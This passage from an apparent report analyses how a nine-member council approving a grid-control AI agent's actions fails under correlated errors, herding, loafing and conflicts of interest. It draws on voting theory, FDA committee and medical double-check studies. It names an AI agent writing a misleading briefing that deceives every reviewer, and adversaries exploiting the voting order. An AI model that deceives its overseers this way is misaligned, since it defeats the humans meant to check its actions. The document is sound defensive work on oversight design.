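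Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when estimates have correlated errors, the upper limits on their combined precision and value tend to be very low. Even weak correlation matters in a large group. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), the vote share of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1 between votes is about as steady as that of ten independent voters.

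The ceiling of 1/ρ assumes that every pair of members is equally correlated, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns against treating it as a general limit. Adding members who make different mistakes from the existing ones lowers the average correlation and can take the council past the old ceiling.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families, which judged how two sentences relate to each other. On the main test the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

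Kohli reports effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators on the same kinds of question, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, so a mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct. The comparison therefore probably makes people look more independent than they are.

### Why the effective number does not give the risk of a wrong approval

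The formula is about averages, but a council counts votes against a threshold. As He and Yu point out, two groups can have the same individual error rates and the same correlation between pairs, but very different chances that many members will make the same mistake together.

For example, in two versions of the grid council, all nine members are honest, each approves 20% of bad actions, and ρ is about 0.2, so the effective number is about 3.4.

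In the first version, half of the bad proposals have obvious flaws, and each member approves 2% of them. The other half have subtle flaws, and each member approves 38% of those. Within each half, members judge independently.

In the second version, a single cause, such as a misleading briefing written by the AI agent, leads all nine members to approve the same 5% of bad actions. Each member independently approves about 15.8% of the rest, so each still approves 20% of bad actions overall.

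| Threshold, out of nine | Bad actions approved, independent errors | Bad actions approved, obvious and subtle flaws | Bad actions approved, one cause misleads all nine in 5% of cases | Good actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 11.3% | 5.7% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.31% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 99.2% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 5.0% | 95% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 0.13% | 5.0% | 77% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 0.008% | 5.0% | 39% |

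The last column assumes that members judge good actions independently and approve 90% of them, as before.

Under the six-of-nine rule, both kinds of correlation make wrong approvals more than ten times as common. Raising the threshold still helps a great deal when the flaws are subtle, because nine people seldom all miss the same flaw. But when the briefing is misleading, even requiring unanimity leaves the risk of wrong approval at 5%, and it blocks most good actions.

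This floor is the lower limit that He and Yu derived for AI validators. To prove it, let C be the event that a shared cause makes at least k members approve a bad action, and let A be the event that the council approves that action.

Whenever C happens, A happens too.
Therefore P(A) ≥ P(C).

If the briefing deceived 900 readers together just as often, the floor would still be 5%.

A shared influence that only makes a proposal harder to judge has a milder effect. *Odds Law* proves that if members remain more likely to be right than wrong in every situation, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, and correlation only slows the improvement. The subtle flaws meet this condition, since each member approves them 38% of the time. A very large council that required two-thirds of the votes would reject almost all of them, even though its effective number of members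 could never exceed about five.

### What correlation between pairs can guarantee

The effective number does give a minimum for how often a majority is right. Arrhenius and Markström restate a theorem that Ladha published in 1992, which covers dependent votes and needs only the members' average accuracy and the correlations between pairs. For equally skilled, equally correlated members who are each right with probability p, above one half, the theorem says that a majority is right with a probability of at least

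m(p − ½)² / (m(p − ½)² + p(1 − p))

where m is the effective number. With p = 0.8 and m = 3.4, this guarantees that a five-of-nine majority will refuse at least 66% of bad actions. The two councils in the table actually refuse about 89% and 94%. With a correlation of 0.2, the guarantee never rises above 74%, however many members join.

The guarantee is low because it has to cover every pattern of errors that fits the same pairwise correlations. A company that knows only those correlations cannot tell whether its council resembles the one with subtle flaws or the one with the misleading briefing. To find out, it has to measure how often many members fail on the same test proposal.

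Members' errors can also be negatively correlated, which helps the council. Arrhenius and Markström describe an extreme case in which a different random set of members, always just over half, is right on each vote. The majority is therefore always right, although each member is barely more accurate than a coin toss. A council would come closer to this case if each member tended to notice what the others overlooked.

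### When a unanimous vote is weaker evidence

If members err independently, each yes vote adds evidence that a proposal is sound. Nine yes votes multiply the odds that it is sound by about 757,000, while a vote of six to three multiplies them by 16.

With the misleading briefing, members unanimously approve a sound proposal 39% of the time and a flawed one 5% of the time. Nine yes votes are therefore weak evidence that a proposal is sound, multiplying the odds by less than eight. A vote of six to three multiplies them by about 60, because the three refusals show that the briefing did not deceive everyone.

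The reversal is this sharp because the example assumes that the cause never leaves even one dissenter. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) found that the reversal can also happen in a more gradual model, when members' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Unanimous verdicts from Kohli's AI judges were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

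In Li and Hai's model, each member's impression of a proposal has a shared part and a personal part. A larger council averages out the personal part but not the shared one. If each member is right 80% of the time and the correlation between their impressions is 0.3, a majority of infinitely many members would still be wrong about 6% of the time. As the correlation approaches 1, the result under any threshold approaches that of asking one person.

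Li and Hai tested whether choosing a different threshold could compensate for members erring together. They used 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to trick questions. Choosing the threshold according to how harmful each of the two errors would be, while assuming that the models erred independently, reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with majority voting. Taking correlation into account reduced it by another 3 percentage points.

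These were AI models rather than people, but the result is similar in the grid example. If a flaw does 10,000 times as much harm as a sound update does good, six remains the best threshold even with the misleading briefing, although the council should trust its vote much less.

### When everyone reads the same file

Condorcet's theorem treats each vote as a separate observation of the truth. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, argue that jurors seldom have separate observations, because the law usually requires them to decide only on what they see and hear in court. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, and adding jurors doesn't make it less misleading.

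In one model of jury decisions, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. For any body of evidence, the ideal verdict is the one that the best possible reader would give without knowing the truth. Each juror independently has a better than even chance of reaching that verdict, so as the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to reach it. The majority's chance of being right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

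The same limit applies to the grid council. Suppose the file on a flawed update is so misleading 5% of the time that even an ideal reader would approve the update, and each member reads any file correctly five times out of six. Each member still approves 20% of flawed updates, as before, and the council approves about 4.9% under the six-of-nine rule. With more members and the same two-thirds requirement, the council's share would approach 5%.

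Requiring all nine votes would reduce wrong approvals to about 1%, seemingly better than the ideal reader, but only because at least one of the nine members usually misreads the misleading file and votes no. The same kind of misreading would block most sound updates.

Discussion does not remove the limit either. Dietrich and List note that the jurors' whole deliberation can count as part of the shared evidence, in which case their votes depend on that larger body of evidence. A discussion can still help if a member brings in a fact that the file left out, but nine people who can only reinterpret the same file still depend on its quality.

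Dietrich and List's published version (2004) adds that some standards of proof may be unreachable for a jury of any size. In the grid example, a favourable ideal reading occurs in 5% of flawed cases and at most 100% of sound ones, so it can multiply the odds that a proposal is sound by at most 20. If 999 of every 1,000 proposals are sound, the odds after any vote cannot exceed about 20,000 to 1, whereas nine independent yes votes would have raised them to more than 750 million to 1. If a flaw does more than 20,000 times as much harm as a sound update does good, then no matter who votes for the firmware, the company should not install it based on that file.

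### Do people who work separately make the same mistakes?

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. They calculated the reliability of this method, called N-version programming, by assuming that separately written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this assumption.

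Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each student. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

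Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the early analysis found that shared faults always involved both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems also made several of the same mistakes as others. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

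The students could err together without copying one another because many of them found the same parts of the problem hard. Their situation is closer to that of the council facing subtle flaws than to that of the one with a misleading briefing. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. A group of three would have been less safe, because two programs with a shared fault could outvote the third.

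Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently. They had tested one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that small differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures. A council whose engineers have different employers but use the same methods may have the same problem.

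### Counting the faults behind an approval

A company may not have enough past votes to estimate how its members' errors are correlated, but it can find out what information each member relied on. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) propose a measure based on that information. The designer lists the faults that could occur in the sources, such as a corrupted document or a broken sensor, and records which members each fault could reach. The measure is the smallest number of faults that together reach enough members to approve an action. Each member's private error also counts as a fault that reaches only that member, so the measure cannot exceed the threshold.

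In one example, any three of five reviewers can approve an action, and three of them rely on the same out-of-date readings from a monitoring system. The measure is the smallest number of faults that can cause a wrong approval, so here it is one. If only two reviewers used those readings, a wrong approval would need a second fault affecting a third reviewer, and the measure would be two. If no two reviewers shared a source, it would be three.

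On the grid council, four members might rely on a laboratory's test report, three on the operator's fault logs and two on the supplier's design files. Fewer than six members rely on any single source, but seven rely on either the test report or the fault logs, so the measure is two.

Adding members while keeping the threshold at six can't raise the number of faults needed for a mistaken approval. Any six of the original nine members can still approve an action, so the same two faults are still enough. Adding members can lower the number, however. If two newcomers also rely on the laboratory, six members depend on its report, and one fault is enough.

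The company could instead raise the threshold to eight. The two largest sources together reach only seven members, so the measure rises to three, but more good actions will fail to win approval. Alternatively, two of the laboratory's four readers could run their own tests on separate relays. Any two faults would then reach at most five members, so the measure would be three with the threshold still at six.

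The measure can miss hidden connections, as can Malkhi and Reiter's list of groups that might fail together. For example, the laboratory and the operator may have copied their data from the same database. Finding such a connection can lower the measure but never raise it, so a high value may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

The measure also doesn't account for how likely each fault is. Suppose one council can be defeated by a single fault that occurs in 0.1% of cases, and another only by two independent faults that each occur in 5% of cases. The first may be safer, because the two faults would occur together in 0.25% of cases. He and Yu stress that a high count is not a probability of safety, and that members with separate sources can still make the same mistake by coincidence. Members may also follow one another's votes.

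The measure was tested in computer simulations, with no human reviewers or real AI models. In one set, two of three simulated reviewers had to approve, and one source was faulty. When all three relied on that source, they approved 97% of bad actions, and labeling them as different AI models made almost no difference. When each had a separate source, they approved 6.7%. Disagreement among the reviewers also rose from about 26% of cases to 91%, which could alert an operator that a source was wrong.

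These results follow largely from the error rates that He and Yu programmed into the simulated reviewers, so they confirm that the software behaves as the theory predicts, but not that people or AI models would. He and Yu also prepared 120 realistic tasks for testing real models, such as deciding whether to delete a copy of a database that may still be in use, but they report no results from them.

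Each of those tasks comes with three sets of evidence, and any fault-free set is enough to reveal the danger. In real cases, a set may not reveal the danger even when it has no faults. If the firmware flaw shows up only in the supplier's design files, the two members who read them will reject the update, but the other seven can approve it in good faith.

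## Do committee members act as independent checks?

Nine members who each read a different file can still make the same mistake if they copy one another, or let a flaw through if each relies on the others to look for it.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on copying. Students in groups of seven to nine said aloud, in seating order, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. Without this pressure, people make mistakes on the task less than 1% of the time. The 123 real subjects accepted the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

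One person who contradicted the subject had almost no effect. Two produced errors 13.6% of the time and three 31.8%, but larger groups of up to fifteen had little more effect than three. Subjects made errors about a quarter as often when they had an ally who gave the right answers. Even a dissenter whose answers were worse than the majority's reduced errors to 9%, so subjects seem to have needed someone else to disagree with the majority more than they needed help judging the lines.

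In interviews afterwards, some subjects who had gone along with the group said they had concluded it was right, while others said they had suspected it was wrong. A private ballot would help a council member who sees the flaw in the firmware but is afraid to say so, but it wouldn't help one who has heard three colleagues approve and no longer believes there is a flaw. That member needs to reach a judgment before hearing the colleagues' views.

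Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each right answer, the error rate fell to 25%. They also asked five political questions. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. The average gap over the five political questions was 38 percentage points.

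High stakes may not stop committee members from copying each other. The franc reward did reduce conformity, but Franzen and Mader also describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a reward for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks and increased it on hard ones. People who badly want the right answer but can't work it out may look harder at what everyone else is saying. Judging relay firmware is a hard task, so higher stakes could make committee members copy each other more.

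Still, *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such findings, points out that about 68% of the answers in Asch's misleading rounds were independent. These subjects were also students among strangers, with no relevant expertise and no chance to discuss the question, so evidence about experts making real decisions has to come from elsewhere.

### Experts who voted in turn

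The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on the drugs and medical devices it finds hardest to judge. The advice isn't binding, but the agency usually follows it. Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn, giving their reasons as they went. At a 1999 meeting on Vioxx, a painkiller later withdrawn over safety problems, the chair asked a Dr Katona to begin. Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

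Members of FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously since August 2007, usually by pressing buttons. They announce and explain their votes only after the count. The FDA made the change to stop later voters from following earlier ones.

Newham and Midjord (2019) used the change to estimate how much members had followed one another in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*. They collected 10,466 votes cast from 1996 to 2014 on 813 questions about new drugs. The committees were unanimous on 48% of questions under the old system and 29% under the new one.

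Experts also agree when the evidence is clear, so more agreement does not prove that anyone copied. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model with two types of member. One type votes only on a private impression of the drug. The other also considers the votes already cast, and may vote against that impression if enough of them disagree with it. Simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they can't see one another's choices. The exact sequence of spoken votes then shows how much earlier votes influenced later ones.

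The study estimated that about half of the members were willing to follow earlier votes. Only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were actual "herd votes", meaning that the member would have voted differently without hearing the others. This share is much lower because members' own impressions usually agreed with the earlier votes. An estimated 55% of temporary members were willing to follow, compared with 38% of regular members, which is a concern for any council that brings in an outside specialist for one meeting.

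In the model, members who follow their colleagues sometimes drop a mistaken impression because the colleagues were right. Newham and Midjord found that simultaneous voting still did better on average, because in rare cases members followed one another to the wrong decision. The advantage was largest when members had poor information to begin with.

### What following would do to the council of nine

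The 9% rate of herd votes comes from committees in which nobody was trying to cause herding, so the rate could be higher when someone is. An adversary who controls two members of the grid council could try to have them vote first so that others follow.

Suppose each honest member has a 50% chance of being a follower. Followers approve anything once at least three votes are in and all of them are yes, which is roughly the point at which Asch's groups reached their full effect. Otherwise they vote on their own reading, as the other honest members always do, and wrongly approve 20% of bad actions. Newham and Midjord's model happens to give FDA members a wrong private impression 20% of the time too. Under the six-of-nine rule, the council then approves these shares of bad actions:

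| Who is compromised | Everyone votes at once | Members vote in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.31% | 0.51% |
| Two members, who vote last | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Two members, who vote first | 3.3% | 8.4% |

If every member is honest, voting in turn instead of simultaneously makes little difference to the risk of a wrong approval in absolute terms. If the two compromised members vote first, one honest mistake by the third voter is enough to start a run of approvals, and the risk is about two and a half times as high as in a simultaneous vote. The exact figures depend on a crude rule for when members follow earlier votes, but the order of voting matters under any rule of this kind. An adversary who can learn the order in advance knows which members are worth bribing.

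### Did the experts copy votes, or discuss less?

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a later study in *Management Science*, offers a different explanation for the unanimous votes. It covers 1,091 questions put to a vote at 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016, including meetings on devices. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences between the meetings, products and members.

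A simultaneous vote should improve the discussion that comes before it, because members who want to know their colleagues' views have to ask before voting. When members vote in turn, someone who votes late can wait to hear several colleagues vote and explain themselves.

Researchers measured how widely the words spoken at each committee meeting varied in meaning, using software that places words with similar meanings close together in an abstract space. The variation increased after 2007. The share of questions that members addressed to one another by name also rose, from 8.0% to 9.9%, and quieter members did a larger share of the talking.

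Meetings with a wider spread of words were less often unanimous. This wider discussion explained about half of the fall in unanimity, and the rest was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that the usual explanation based on copying was incomplete.

That seems right, but their result doesn't rule out copying. The effect that discussion didn't explain was nearly as large as the part it did, though too uncertain to distinguish from chance. A drug that is hard to judge could also cause both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote, without the discussion causing the split. A wide range of words is also only a rough sign that members learned something useful.

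Newham and Midjord's model has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out discussion. In their simulations, copying earlier votes was enough to raise the share of unanimous votes by 14 to 17 percentage points, close to the real difference of 19. But members under the old system would also have agreed more often if they had talked less and shared the same narrow view of a drug. The order of the votes can help separate these explanations, because copying depends on who has already voted, whereas a poor discussion affects everyone. In Newham and Midjord's simpler comparisons, members voting in turn were about five or six percentage points more likely to match the vote just before theirs, which fits either explanation. This tendency grew slightly with each seat, as it would if members were copying, but the evidence for that growth was weak.

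Both things probably happened. The grid council should vote simultaneously either way, but the dispute matters more for a council that never meets. If nine engineers approve proposals separately on their phones, hiding the votes prevents copying, but they miss whatever the FDA's committees gained from better discussions.

### Did the committees make better decisions?

The *Management Science* study also tracked 215 drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. Of those judged under the old voting system, 8.6% later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 3.4% under the new one. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest safety label, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

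These numbers are encouraging but small. Six of 70 drugs were withdrawn in one group and five of 145 in the other. In an analysis that adjusted for time on sale, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

Even that fall has another possible explanation. Before the change, 39% of the approved drugs carried a boxed warning from the start, and afterwards 53% did. If the FDA had become more willing to issue warnings at approval, fewer dangerous drugs would have received their first warning later, whatever the committees did. A fairer measure is the share of drugs that later needed either a new boxed warning or a stronger one. It fell from 29% (20 of 70) to 14% (20 of 145), although problems with the newer drugs had had less time to emerge.

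All the committees switched systems on the same day, so none kept the old one for comparison. Other changes around 2007, including the FDA's tighter rules on members' financial ties, could have contributed to the fall in unanimity and the broader discussions. Both results survived several checks, such as looking only at the three years on either side of the switch and comparing meetings with the same chair. Those checks make a gradual change less likely as the cause, but they can't rule out another reform that arrived at the same time.

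### The people who speak first

Members who vote simultaneously still speak in turn during the discussion. David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee studied this speaking order in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, using meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005, when the panel used both sequential and simultaneous voting. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority under both systems.

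Copying could produce this pattern, even though a member who follows the others should end up in the majority. If the first speakers persuade some of those who follow, their side tends to become the majority, and the remaining dissenters are mostly people who spoke later. The finding comes from a single panel and only from votes on which members disagreed. The seats were not assigned at random, so the people in the later seats may have differed in some other way.

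"Someone has to speak first," Broniatowski said in a statement quoted in *Can the Seating Arrangements of FDA's Advisory Panels Influence Voting Outcomes?* (Gaffney, 2013), and that person will probably have some influence. Broniatowski wanted committees to understand such influences and use them well instead of trying to remove them. Gaffney suggested a random speaking order, which would prevent the same person, or the same adversary, from having the advantage every time, although the first speaker would still be just as influential.

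### Does a second checker add a second check?

In a group, some members may not read the file. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. Participants did several jobs at once, one of which was to cross-check an automated system, either alone or with a partner. In experiments of this kind, people who knew that a partner was also watching checked significantly less than people working alone. In one of them, two partners together did not make significantly more checks than one person. Telling people that the researchers would track their individual performance reduced the effect.

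Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades, particularly when giving medicine to children. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, and one nearly always did. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent, while 92.5% were "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for example by announcing the dose before the other had worked it out.

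Where the rules required a double-check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to contain an error than doses that didn't. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses. Too few of the checks were independent for the study to show whether independent checks work. A review by Koyama and colleagues (abstract reposted by IVTEAM) also found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones.

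Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when no rule required it, and these were less likely to contain errors than doses for which a double-check was optional but not done. The nurses may have asked for help when something looked wrong, which would give a colleague a reason to look. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful anyway.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* draws on interviews and observations on children's wards, which help explain how a required check becomes a formality. The wards were short of staff and time, and the medicines and patients were familiar. One nurse said of a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts, "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today." This is true of most doses, as it is of most firmware updates.

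### Six nuclear warheads and a row of missed checks

Several successive checks can all miss the same mistake, even when nuclear weapons are involved. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Louisiana, where the Air Force was to retire them. The missiles should have carried no nuclear warheads, but six of them did. The crews who took them out of storage, moved them and loaded them onto a B-52 bomber all failed to notice. Before take-off, a member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the six without warheads. The aircraft stood overnight at Minot without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads were missing from storage.

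Each of these crews could assume that an earlier one had checked, and a careful check at any stage would have stopped the flight. But shirking is not the only explanation. The Air Force blamed eroded weapons-handling standards at the two bases, a cause common to all the crews.

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned about both problems in 2004, when he wrote about guards at nuclear sites. Engineers add backup pumps because the presence of one pump doesn't change how another works, but guards know about one another, so each may become less alert. A shared weakness may also defeat all the guards at once. Sagan's third warning was that people take more risks when they feel well protected. On the grid, the company might let the AI agent propose riskier changes because a council now reviews them, and the added risk could cancel out the safety gained from the council's votes.

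A group loses its advantage over a single reviewer if being in the group makes each member careless enough. If one reviewer working alone wrongly approves 20% of bad actions, two reviewers who must both approve are no better once each wrongly approves about 45%. Under the six-of-nine rule, with independent errors and nobody compromised, the council approves 20% of bad actions when each member wrongly approves about 47%. Joining the council would therefore have to more than double each member's error rate before the company would do better with one careful engineer. In Hossain's study, volunteers who saw only a short description of an action approved 55% of the harmful ones, so an error rate that high is quite possible for members who only skim.

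### When a second reader does help

In breast cancer screening, a second reader can catch cancers that the first missed. Two specialists examine each mammogram in many European programmes, and some programmes "blind" the second reader by hiding the first reader's decision. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms read this way. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers called back another 612 women for tests, and 82 of them had cancer, which increased the number found by 13%. The other 530 women had further tests but did not have cancer.

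Either reader could call a woman back for more tests, however confident the other was. A member of the grid council has no such power, because under the six-of-nine rule, six members can approve an action even if the other three see the flaw.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers of mammograms who could see the first reader's decision with those who couldn't, across 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed about 75% of the time if they could see that decision and 70% if they couldn't. The English programme sends disagreements to a third reader or a group, so a second reader who copies a callback prevents that further review.

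Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader called back fewer women for tests, and 22.1% of those who returned had cancer, compared with 20.6% at the other centres. Both groups of centres found cancer in about the same share of all women screened. Part of the difference may come from the centres themselves, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also called back slightly fewer women at the centres that hid their decisions.

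In England, second readers copied the first reader only in decisions to call a woman back. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second called her back about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they knew the first decision. This is mildly reassuring for an approval council, since an adversary would want members to copy an earlier "looks fine". But nearly all mammograms are clear, so a second reader learns very little from hearing that a colleague found nothing. A council member learns much more from a colleague's approval of a disputed firmware update. In a less reassuring Dutch comparison that Cooper and colleagues cite, pairs caught 83% of cancers when the second reader didn't know the first decision and 76% when they did, though the blinded pairs also led to more biopsies on healthy women.

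### Judge alone, then discuss, then vote together

Together, the studies favour having each member reach a judgment alone and write it down, with reasons, before the members discuss what they found. All members should then vote at the same time.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* gives a practical rule for the private step. The second nurse should compare the prepared dose with the original order, and finish before looking at the first nurse's check. On the grid council, each member would work from the laboratory's results, not from a colleague's notes on them. Writing the judgment down also makes it harder to skip the reading, because a missing judgment is easy to notice. If the company later compares these judgments with what test proposals were designed to contain, members know that somebody tracks their individual work, which reduced loafing in the experiments.

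Private answers reduce copying too. *Would You Go Along With The Crowd* (allaboutpsychology) reports that conformity fell substantially when Asch let subjects record their answers privately. Some conformity remained, presumably because those subjects had already heard the group. The council's members would write their answers before hearing from anyone else.

Members should discuss the case after writing down their judgments, even though discussion makes them less independent. Otherwise, a member who has noticed an odd test result has no way to tell the other eight. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how FDA committees learn during their meetings. It found that deliberation makes recommendations significantly more accurate, and that cutting the time for it would generally do a lot of harm. The model covers what members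 learn by questioning the FDA's staff and the manufacturer more than what they learn from one another. The grid council should therefore have the laboratory's engineers in the room and enough time to question them.

The *Management Science* study's advice is to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". A secretary could follow it by collecting the written pages and circulating a list of the findings without names or verdicts. The list would include "Relay 14 tripped late in two of the forty runs" but not "I intend to approve". Asch's results suggest another benefit, since a member with a private doubt who sees someone else's doubt on the list has an ally before the discussion begins. The members could then speak in a random order.

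None of these studies tested the whole sequence. The FDA's reform changed only the vote, and the evidence for writing verdicts down first comes from studies of students judging lines, nurses and radiologists. Writing verdicts down first might even do harm if members become attached to them. Keeping the verdicts private should help, because a member can then change sides without anyone knowing.

The company could also compare the written judgments with the final vote. If members split five to four in writing and then approve the firmware nine to zero, either someone made a very good argument or members began following one another, and the company should find out which before it installs the firmware. If the two counts never differ, the discussion may not be worth the time it takes.

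An urgent request doesn't leave time for all of these steps. If the agent asks to isolate a substation within the hour, the council could skip the written reasons and shorten the discussion. Simultaneous voting adds almost no delay, so the council has little reason to drop it.

### Should later approvers see the earlier approvals?

EP-QUORUM's advice for important votes in which members sign in turn, to show each member what the earlier signers decided, is nearly the opposite.

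An inspector who has to confirm that the engineers ran the right tests needs to see the test record. The engineers' approvals show only that the engineers were satisfied, and an inspector who sees them may be tempted to copy them.

When all nine members answer the same question, the advice recreates the system that the FDA abandoned. It may be worse in one respect, because FDA members heard a spoken reason with each vote, whereas a signed approval can appear on a screen without one. The roster also fixes the signing order in advance, so an adversary can see whose approval everyone else will read first.

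In ordered mode, each approval must contain a hash of the one before, so a member who receives the request knows that everyone earlier in the line has approved, even if the screen hides their decisions. The grid council should use threshold mode, in which any six members can sign in any order, and the software should hide all approvals until the vote closes.

Software could protect the written judgments with the kind of hash function the protocol already uses. Each member would submit a hash of their judgment combined with a long random number, then reveal the judgment and the number once all nine hashes were in. Nobody could read a judgment from its hash, and if a member altered their judgment after hearing the discussion, it would no longer match the hash they had submitted.

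## How are committee votes bought or coerced, and does secrecy help?

Someone who pays or threatens council members can sway a vote even when the voting procedures are good. Financial ties are the mildest form of this influence. The FDA's advisory committees provide unusually good evidence about them, because researchers can compare members' votes with the financial interests they reported.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) compared members' financial ties with their votes, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it that members without ties had. If members without ties vote for a drug 70% of the time, members with ties only to the sponsor would vote for it about 78% of the time. Members who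 sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor had 4.97 times the odds, or about 92% on the same assumption. There was no detectable difference in voting between members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors and members with none.

Advisory seats may not cause the favourable votes, since companies may invite experts who already like their products. Either way, members who hold such seats would make the grid council less safe. Suppose three of the nine members advise the relay supplier, and the ratio of 4.97 also applies to bad actions, which Pham-Kanter did not measure. Each of the three would then approve 55% of bad actions instead of 20%. With independent errors, the six-of-nine council would approve 2.4% of bad actions instead of 0.31%. Three advisers who sincerely read every file could therefore do almost as much damage as two members whose votes an adversary controls completely,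 who would raise the figure to 3.3%.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. The broader definition may combine ties that influence votes in different ways, which would fit Pham-Kanter's result for members who also had ties to competitors. The paper also found that members' expertise influenced their votes more than conflicts did. After a law effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and members voted for approval more often.

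*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, *Value in Health*, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts of interest were linked to members' votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The grid council could therefore hear biased testimony even if none of its members had ties to the supplier.

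These studies can count only the ties that somebody reported. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, the FDA looks for conflicts by reviewing a form that members fill out. Ties can also run through an organisation, and Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives whose advocacy groups receive money from drug companies. Overall, the evidence gives more reason to worry about close ties to one interested company than about financial ties in general.

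### Twenty-two voters whom everyone could name

A briber needs to know whom to approach. On 2 December 2010, the 22 voting members of the executive committee of FIFA, football's world governing body, chose Russia to host the 2018 World Cup and Qatar the 2022 one. Qatar beat the United States by 14 votes to 8, so four of Qatar's voters could have reversed the result by switching.

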